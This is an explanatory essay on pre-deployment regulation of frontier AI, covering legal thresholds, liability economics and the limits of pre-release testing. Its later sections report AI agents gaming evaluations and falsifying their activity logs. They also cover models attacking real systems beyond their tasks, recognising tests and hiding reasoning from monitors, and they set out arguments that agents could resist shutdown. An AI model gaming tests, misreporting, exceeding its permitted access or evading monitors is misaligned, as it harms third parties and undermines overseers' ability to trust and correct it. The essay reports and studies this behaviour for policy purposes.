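# Regulating AGI before deployment, and who controls a deployment

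## What does it mean to regulate AGI before deployment?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Regulating it before deployment means placing legal duties on the companies that build such systems, which they must meet before anyone uses a system. Depending on the law, a company may have to publish its safety plans, run tests, notify a regulator or wait for permission. Lawyers call this preventive, or *ex ante*, regulation. Most countries already regulate new medicines this way, allowing sales only after a regulator has accepted the maker's trial results.

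Supporters want something similar for AI because nobody can fully predict how a very capable system will behave, and because some harms can't be undone. But someone has to be responsible for carrying out the duty, and the power to start, change and stop an AI system often lies with several companies, and sometimes with a government too.

### Why the laws avoid the word AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave out economic value and define AGI as AI that matches the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities worth 10% each, using tasks adapted from psychologists' tests of people. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 57% overall and zero for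 storing new long-term memories.

A system that did most office jobs better than people but forgot each day's work by the next morning might well count as AGI under the charter, but it would score below 100% on the ability test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes this kind of conflict to the leading definitions measuring different quantities, so the same system can meet one definition and fail another. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions, including the ability to automate AI research and the power to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

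The dispute became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that researchers were divided too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, thinks today's systems still need far too much data and computing power to qualify. If a statute's duties began "when AGI arrives", a company and its regulator would be left arguing over whether it applied yet.

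A better reason to avoid the word "AGI" is that a system well short of it could still pose serious risks in cybersecurity or biological research, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Most laws therefore regulate "frontier models", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues did much to shape this category in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They also admitted that their wording was too imprecise for a statute.

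### Where the line falls

Legislators have mostly replaced that wording with a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of a California statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. New York and Illinois use the same figure. The European Union treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk" by default.

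*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, reaching the 10²⁶ threshold would take 160,000 of those chips running for a week. The threshold appeals to legislators partly because few companies can afford that much computing. In July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶, with forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

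Training computation is a practical threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. It is much less useful as a measure of danger. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold and 3% of the Californian one, yet according to the draft treaty it was near the state of the art in August 2025. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models in that family improve when given more computing time per question. This computation happens after training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the European threshold excludes it.

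A law can also look at the size of the company. SB 53 does this as a second step. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, becomes a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Size is a poor guide on its own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group that advised the state's governor, warned that such tests can miss a small firm with an influential model and cover a large company from another industry that is only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan still prefer regulating companies to regulating models, but would base the trigger on something closer to the activity, such as a firm's yearly spending on AI research.

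Legislators care about capability, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A law could apply to models based on their test results, but those results exist only once there is a model to test, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends using computation as an easy first filter at most, followed by other measures. The EU's law already allows some of this, since its regulator may also consider a model's test results or its number of business users.

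### The life of a model

Training starts with a large cluster of specialised chips and a model full of random numbers. As the model works through its training data, the training software adjusts those numbers until the model can write, program or solve problems. The finished numbers are the model's *weights*. They are worth stealing because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

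The company that trains the model is its *developer*. Its staff test the model during training and afterwards, and outside evaluators may test it too. The developer may then use the model for real work inside the company, often well before the public hears of it. This is *internal deployment*. A limited release to chosen customers or testers may follow.

General release takes two forms. The developer can offer the model as a hosted service, where the weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner runs, and customers send requests over the internet. The company whose computers run the model is the *host*. The developer can also publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, which makes it an *open-weight model*. Anyone can then download a copy and change it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

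An *operator* usually comes between the host and the public. This is the business or agency that builds the model into a service and decides what the service may do. EU law calls an organisation that uses a system under its own authority a "deployer". The *user* is the person who types the question or reads the answer. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops its models and also operates ChatGPT, while Microsoft has supplied computing hardware.

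A model can still change after release, when its developer retrains it, an operator connects it to new tools, or someone else alters a downloaded copy. Lawyers call a change that is large enough to trigger new legal duties a *substantial modification*. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it leaves the largest developers to describe, in their published safety frameworks, how they decide when a model counts as substantially modified.

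The phrase "before deployment" is therefore ambiguous. In ordinary speech, a company deploys a model when it starts using it, even internally. Under many legal texts, only use by someone outside the developer counts. By that narrower definition, a developer could rely on a model for serious work for months "before deployment". Smith (2024) adds in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that some dangers come even earlier, since a thief could steal a model from a badly secured computing cluster during training.

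### From publication to prohibition

Some preventive duties are much heavier than others. The lightest is **publication**. California's SB 53 requires a developer to post a report about a new frontier model before or when it releases the model, but no official has to read or approve the report first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

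A duty of **testing** goes further, because the developer must produce evidence as well as disclose what it has. Its effect depends heavily on who picks the tests. California requires large developers to write their own frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, follow them, and publish summaries of the results. Illinois also requires annual audits by an independent third party.

Another approach is **notice with a waiting period**, in which the developer tells a regulator that it plans to release a model and then waits a fixed number of days so that officials can object. If they don't, the release goes ahead.

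Under an **approval** rule, the developer may not release the model, or in some schemes even train it, until a regulator has found the evidence of safety sufficient. This approval usually takes the form of a licence. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. A legislature could instead require a single licence at release, with conditions on how the model was trained.

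**Prohibition** is the strictest duty. The draft treaty mentioned above would ban any training run over 10²⁴ operations, though its drafters say they would have preferred a limit based on capability if they had a way to measure it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four specify a threshold for the ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Three of those four also set a lower threshold, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

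Two other legal tools often come up in the same arguments. An *emergency order* is a government's instruction to restrict or stop a particular system that is already in development or use. It responds to a specific alarm, whereas a preventive duty binds every developer above the threshold, whether or not there is an alarm. *Liability* applies after harm, when an injured person or a public prosecutor takes a company to court and the company pays if it loses. Fear of paying may well make a company more careful beforehand, but the company decides what care to take. A fine for skipping a required report differs from liability because the regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt.

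One bill can combine several of these tools. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that it would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

### Control is one question, responsibility another

Much of the debate about AI regulation conflates three questions. The first is whether the law should act before release at all, which depends on how severe and permanent the likely harms are, how much tests can reveal, and what would be lost by delay. The second is who controls a particular deployment, a factual question settled by the contracts, who holds the passwords, and where the weights are stored. The third is who should be legally responsible for the deployment. Legislators decide this, and they need not choose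 the party in control.

A hospital might use AI to summarise patients' records and suggest doses, and one night the suggested doses might start coming out wrong. In this example, a developer trained the model and a cloud company runs it on its own computers. The hospital's technical staff have built it into the software that doctors use on the wards, so the hospital is the operator and the doctors are the users.

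The hospital can switch the feature off within minutes, though only for its own patients. The cloud company can cut off every hospital it serves. The developer can correct the model, but if the cloud company runs its own copy under contract, the developer may have no direct way to stop or replace it.

If the model is above California's threshold, SB 53 requires whoever trained it, in this case the developer, to publish a report before release. The cloud company and the hospital owe no such report, although either could shut the system down that night and the developer perhaps could not. A legislature could put the duty on the hospital instead, but the hospital would then have to provide evidence of safety without having seen how the developer trained the model.

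## Why act before release and not after harm?

Patients injured by the wrong doses in the hospital example could sue, and that threat already gives the hospital and its suppliers a reason to check the software. The law handles many everyday risks this way. So anyone who wants to impose duties before release has to show why the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't be enough for AGI.

The usual starting point is the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal article 1984) names four conditions that determine whether to regulate before harm or rely on lawsuits after it: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought societies mostly choose sensibly between the two, leaving typical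 accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

### The four conditions applied to AGI

Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which is a reason to leave decisions to them. A developer has seen the training data and the internal test results and knows what each precaution would cost, while a regulator would have to ask for this information. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that when a regulator can't tell firms apart and has to set one standard for all of them, low-risk firms spend too much on safety and high-risk firms spend too little. Under liability, each firm can match its care to its own risk.

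This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for, say, restaurants. Only a handful of models exceed the Californian threshold, so a regulator could study each one. Developers' knowledge is also incomplete. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argued in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that designers don't fully control what their systems do, especially when a system receives a goal without instructions for reaching it. And a government may know things that a developer doesn't, perhaps from classified work on biological weapons. In Shavell's model, a safety standard can correct the mistake when firms underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

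Administrative cost also slightly favours liability, because courts cost money only when someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to review every release, including the harmless ones. But with so few frontier developers, reviews would cost little compared with the possible losses, and litigation after a disaster with millions of victims would be extremely expensive.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit, however, favors acting before release. Shavell had in mind harms that are hard to trace or that are spread thinly over many people, and AI can cause both. A company whose network has been broken into may never learn which model wrote the attack code. A million people who each lose $50 have little reason to sue. In the hospital example, the developer, the cloud company and the hospital could all blame each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers the extreme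 case of a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to pay damages.

That leaves the ability to pay, which does the most damage to the case for relying on lawsuits.

### A firm that can't pay for the harm

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm (probability times size) is $10 billion. A $2 billion precaution that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so society should want the developer to take it.

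The developer's calculation is different because it can't lose more than the $50 billion it has. Without the precaution, its expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. The precaution reduces that to $0.25 billion. A developer that cares only about money won't spend $2 billion to save $0.25 billion.

Shavell's model has the same structure. A firm compares the cost of care with its expected liability, which is the probability of an accident times the probability of a lawsuit times the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. If victims would sue only half the time, the developer's saving falls to $0.125 billion. A negligence rule, under which a careful firm pays nothing, wouldn't give the developer enough financial reason to take the precaution either. The precaution would then save the developer the whole $0.5 billion, but that is only a quarter of its price.

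Whether a firm would buy the precaution depends on its size. The saving is 0.5% of whatever the firm stands to lose, so it reaches $2 billion for a firm worth $400 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collected firms' valuations for 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had market values in the low trillions, so in this example they would buy the precaution if they expected to be sued. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, would save $1.5 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion, only $0.3 billion. A company's valuation can cross the $400 billion threshold within a year.

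Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considered a much smaller claim of $20 billion and thought the race for market share and founders' overconfidence were worse problems for the industry than inability to pay. But Trout chose $20 billion because it was about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of it. Compulsory insurance could help with large accidents, but it couldn't do much about one as large as the accident in the example.

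*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a company that sells access to its model to other businesses. In that setting, extra liability raises spending on safety because accidents cost the company more, but it also cuts the profits that would pay for that spending. Either effect can be larger, depending on the nature of the safety costs. The company may also pass its liability on through higher access fees, in which case the hospital would be paying for a risk it cannot inspect.

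Regulation need not replace lawsuits. In Shavell's model, the best policy is usually a fairly modest safety standard combined with liability, because liability pushes the riskier firms to do more than the standard requires. The exception is a firm with so little money, or so little chance of being sued, that liability barely affects it. The $50 billion developer is close to that exception when the possible harm is $1 trillion.

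### When is a delay worth its cost?

Showing that developers take too little care isn't enough to justify holding up a release. The delay has to prevent more harm than it costs. Testing helps only if the model would have caused a disaster, the tests catch the problem, and the developer then fixes it or keeps the model back. So a delay is worthwhile when

**probability of disaster × chance that testing catches it × harm > cost of delay.**

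If the same model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and testing would catch half of such problems, testing avoids $5 billion of harm on average. If the model would bring society benefits of $1 billion a month, a three-month delay for testing costs $3 billion, so the delay is worth it. The table shows other numbers for the same three-month delay.

| Chance of disaster | Chance testing catches it | Harm | Average harm avoided | Worth a $3 billion delay? |
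|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |
| 1% | 20% | $1 trillion | $2 billion | No |
| 0.1% | 50% | $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | No |
| 1% | 50% | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| 0.1% | 50% | $10 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

The answer in the first row flips if the chance of disaster drops below 0.6%, testing catches fewer than 30% of problems, the harm is under $600 billion, or the delay lasts longer than five months. These margins are fairly narrow. Trout notes that experts have reached little consensus on how likely major AI catastrophes are. Two people whose estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of ten can reach opposite conclusions, even if they agree on everything else and both do the arithmetic correctly. How much tests catch is a separate dispute that depends on the evidence about the tests themselves.

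Two complications make a delay harder to justify. Tests sometimes raise false alarms, and each one holds back a safe model for longer. A rule also applies to every model above its threshold, so the relevant probability is the average across those models. If one covered model in ten carries a 1% risk and the others carry none, the average is 0.1%, and a three-month wait for all ten is not justified. A short screening of every model, with a longer delay only for those that look dangerous, might be.

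### Harm that nobody can undo

The harm, which the calculation so far treats as fixed, depends heavily on whether anyone can stop a system once it goes wrong. If a defect causes $10 billion of damage a day and the model's host shuts it down after two days, the harm is $20 billion. With a 1% chance of the defect and tests that catch half of such problems, testing avoids $0.1 billion of harm on average, which justifies delaying release by about three days. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the harm might reach $1 trillion. At the same odds, testing would then justify a five-month delay.

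Economists have long held that waiting before an irreversible decision has extra value, because a company can learn more in the meantime. Tan applies this to AGI. A late release postpones or forfeits some benefits, but these are finite and society can mostly recover them later. Tan therefore argues that erring towards delay is better when the numbers are very uncertain.

However, waiting helps only if we learn something in the meantime. Tan assumes the chance of a safe system rises with time spent on safety research, but with diminishing returns. If each year of research halved the remaining risk, a 10% chance of disaster would fall to 5% after one year and 2.5% after two. The second year would remove half as much risk as the first, but the delay would have roughly the same drawbacks, so at some point it should end.

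Tan also describes the worst outcome as infinite, which is a problem because any probability above zero would then justify delaying, forever, any technology that someone can connect to human extinction. Delay can also be irreversible, for instance for a patient who dies before a treatment arrives. Irreversibility is a good reason to enter a large number for the harm in the formula and to be cautious about errors, but regulators still have to compare that harm with the harm caused by delay.

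### Why one careful developer isn't enough

Even a developer that accepts all this may not want to wait while its rivals go ahead. Tan models two rivals racing to release AGI. The winner takes the whole prize, but a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it.

A rival can be better off releasing AGI even when it expects to lose money by doing so. In an invented example, AGI is worth $500 billion to the winner, releasing it costs $100 billion, it has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each rival $10 trillion. A rival that releases first can expect 90% of $500 billion, minus 10% of $10 trillion, minus the $100 billion release cost, which comes to a loss of $650 billion. A rival that waits while the other releases gets no prize and still faces the 10% chance of disaster, so it expects to lose $1 trillion.

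If the cost of the disaster doubles to $20 trillion, the expected loss is $1.65 trillion for releasing and $2 trillion for waiting, so releasing is still $350 billion better. The cost of the disaster is in both sums, so it cancels out. The "suicide region", Tan's term for the range of cases in which rivals release at an expected loss, grows as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the rival is about to release an equally risky system anyway and that second place is worth almost nothing. If both waited, neither would lose anything. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can hold when the harm from a disaster exceeds the gain from being first.

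If a rule bars every competitor from releasing before testing, a developer can test properly without falling behind. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the rewards of racing unchanged. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, illustrates this commercial pressure with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to the essay, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared the car would look overcautious beside its competitors. But a national rule binds only the developers within its reach, and the race Tan has in mind is between the United States and China.

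Tan also proposes an unusual form of liability. A developer would deposit money before release and forfeit it if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. Fully correcting the incentive would require a deposit of twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan admits no company or state could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some releases. Since the penalty depends on a missing certificate, the scheme is in effect a pre-release duty to obtain one, enforced by a very large fine.

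*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which danger builds up through ordinary business decisions. The model concerns AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The cost of having an agent do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the work falls much more slowly because it takes human time. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

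Suppose an agent produces work worth $100 for $1 of computing. A proper check costs $60. One time in a hundred, unchecked work does $10,000 of damage to other people, so the expected damage is $100. The firm earns $99 without the check and $39 with it. Society gains $39 if the firm checks and loses $1 if it doesn't. Unless someone makes the firm pay for the damage, it will skip the check.

Catalini and colleagues warn against letting another AI do the checking, since it may share the first one's blind spots. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn the trade. Their model explains well why the risk would go unpriced, but it gives weaker support for a licence, because the remedies they propose are public investment in verification and liability that makes firms bear the cost of rare, very large losses. The difficulty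 with this kind of liability is that a firm may be unable to pay for losses that large.

### The case against gatekeeping

The oldest objection to acting early is that regulators don't know enough. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, making it hard to change. Trout calls modern AI a classic case. The computation thresholds already show the difficulty, since a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 fell below them.

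The dilemma is an equally strong argument against waiting, so it can't settle by itself when to act. It does suggest starting with duties that produce information and that legislators can easily revise. A regulator can ask what a model did in a particular test without predicting how AI will develop. Trout would rely more on insurers, who can change their prices as they learn, but doubts that a suitable market would form unless the law required developers to buy cover for catastrophes.

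Another objection is that people lose benefits while they wait. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They also note that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want researchers to ask how testing could become faster.

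The cost of delay should include losses like these, which can be large enough to determine whether waiting is worthwhile. If a model would save 1,000 lives a month, and each life is valued at $10 million, every month of waiting costs $10 billion. The $5 billion of harm that testing avoids in the table's first row would then justify waiting only about two weeks.

Rules made in advance can also encourage useful activity. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) bases this argument on the mistakes courts make. A firm that can't predict whether it will lose in court may never launch a useful product, but it may go ahead if meeting a known safety standard reduces or removes the penalties it faces. Victims bear the losses when the standard is too weak, and full immunity would remove the extra care that liability produces in Shavell's model.

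The most developed alternative to gatekeeping is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whichever model causes it, for example by ensuring that hospitals can run safely when their software fails. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades, as electricity's did. If they are right, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

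In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues take rapid progress in AI more seriously but still emphasise resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That is a strong argument against relying on checks before release, which do nothing about a stolen model or one from a country without such checks, whereas a hospital's backup procedures work against any of them.

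Resilience can also make delay less worthwhile. If better defences halved the harm in the table's first row to $500 billion, testing would avoid only $2.5 billion on average, and the three-month delay would no longer be worth its $3 billion cost. But those defences take time to build, and a developer has little reason to pay for backup systems in other people's hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, although they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

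The deeper disagreement is about how bad the worst case could be. Resilience works when people and institutions can recover from the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of AI's harms to be recoverable, including downsides such as inequality that earlier technologies also had. Tan takes seriously the possibility of a disaster that kills everyone, which backup procedures would not help with.

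## How well can tests before release predict what a system will do?

The case for delaying a release depends heavily on how likely tests are to catch a problem. In 2026 testers found some very worrying behaviour, though often while looking for something else.

### What clean trials can rule out

Suppose the developer of the hospital's AI runs 10,000 test cases and every suggested dose is right. The system could still make mistakes that are too rare to have shown up. If each case has the same chance *p* of going wrong, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which failure rate would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

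**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.**

If a system passes 10,000 test cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that bound allows about 30,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day in 100 million uses |
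|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but clean trials alone can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes 300 million trials, which is equivalent to three days of real use.

The same arithmetic gives 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ as the chance that *n* test cases catch a defect that appears with probability *p* in each use. Ten thousand cases would reveal a one-in-10,000 defect 63% of the time, but a one-in-100,000 defect only 10% of the time. The three-month delay for a 1% risk of $1 trillion in harm was worthwhile only if testing caught at least 30% of problems. Ten thousand cases would have that chance of catching a defect only if it appeared at least once in about 28,000 uses.

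Testers can run far fewer trials of AI agents, because one trial can take a day. In the incidents that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, assessed in September 2026, each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. If testers completed forty such runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

### Why real use differs from the test

The 3/n rule holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of real use. If all 10,000 test patients were adults, the clean result provides very little evidence about children. Deliberate misuse also breaks this assumption, because people who want to misuse a model search for requests that get past its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI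 Security Institute*, AISI identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable.

The system can also change after the test. According to CFG, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Connecting a model to new tools can give it new abilities. If the hospital's AI could only suggest doses when it was tested, and the hospital later lets it order drugs from the pharmacy, those tests are a poor guide to what it will do. CFG adds that an agent that keeps learning during use may drift from the version that passed.

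AISI found that raising the limit on computation in its tests changes how capable an agent appears to be. For one series of cybersecurity tasks, it allowed each model 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate its usual measure. A customer who spends more on computation than the tester did may therefore get a more capable system than the one tested.

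### When a system can recognise a test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that better tests won't solve the problem for long-term planning agents. These agents choose actions by how well they expect those actions to serve a goal over a long period. A capable one might work out that people could switch it off, and that it would achieve more of its goal by stopping them.

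Testing whether an agent would try to escape human control is unsafe if the test gives it a real chance to escape, because it may take that chance. If the test offers no real chance, the agent may notice this and behave well until one arrives, so the regulator learns nothing from a pass. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

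The argument holds only if the agent cares about something beyond the task in front of it, since otherwise it gains nothing by waiting. The agent must also be able to tell a test from real use, and testers must have no other way to find out what it would do, such as examining the activity inside the model. Testers could therefore avoid the dilemma with a convincing enough simulation or a reliable method of reading the agent's plans.

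The second of these assumptions looks more plausible than it did in 2024. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but the same report describes OpenAI's finding that its agents write down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

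Clean test results are harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. The models may simply have had no tendency to sabotage, but if a model can recognise tests, a tester also has to show that it didn't behave well only because it was being tested. In May 2026 AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked, but it listed models' limited ability to game tests among the conditions that might not last.

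### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most elaborate failure took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Nobody had realised that some agents' tasks were impossible to complete as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

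These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass, and that stealing the answers was secondary. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some also learned to falsify parts of their own activity records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

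The attack also violates the 3/n rule's assumption that runs are independent. Once one agent found a way to cheat, it could pass the method on to hundreds of others. Ten thousand clean runs of agents working alone would therefore provide little evidence about how they behave together.

METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, so long that they relied on AI agents to analyse them, and the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account, though METR said that any removal important to its conclusions was explained. METR's work did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

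### When the real world looks like a test

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during routine pre-release tests. Each model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to reach a security company's database.

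Anthropic at first described these incidents as operational failures in which Claude had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It later revised that view because Mythos 5 had kept dismissing strong evidence that the targets were real. Researchers reran the model from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real barely changed its actions, but unambiguous proof made it stop. Another model, built by Anthropic for internal research, stopped when it realised its targets were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

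Anthropic's usual checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. A failure can therefore be extremely rare across all tests but very likely in one situation, which a large random sample may not include.

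AISI had a similar incident in July. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, as quoted by Willison, a software developer. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved such actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

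Strictly speaking, this test did not come before every release. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that a limited group of approved US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 around the end of June.

In their October 2026 study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. In some versions, they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm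 real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept a developer's excuse that a model behaved badly in a test because it thought nothing was real. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification while attacking real targets.

The incidents only partly fit the argument of Cohen and colleagues. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, so they were not planning ahead and waiting for a better chance. But there was a trade-off between safety and information, because the behaviour came to light when models could reach real systems. In Anthropic's safe replicas, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and the company is unsure how far those results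 apply to the real world. Replaying a real transcript is a useful compromise, but it is possible only after an incident has happened.

### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

Testers learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They also use monitors, often other AI models, to check an agent's actions or reasoning for signs of trouble. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked both in AISI's pre-release tests and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

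凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved a mathematics problem without writing out any working. AISI estimated that the problem would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Without written working, earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. As models do more without writing anything down, people who read their reasoning can catch less.

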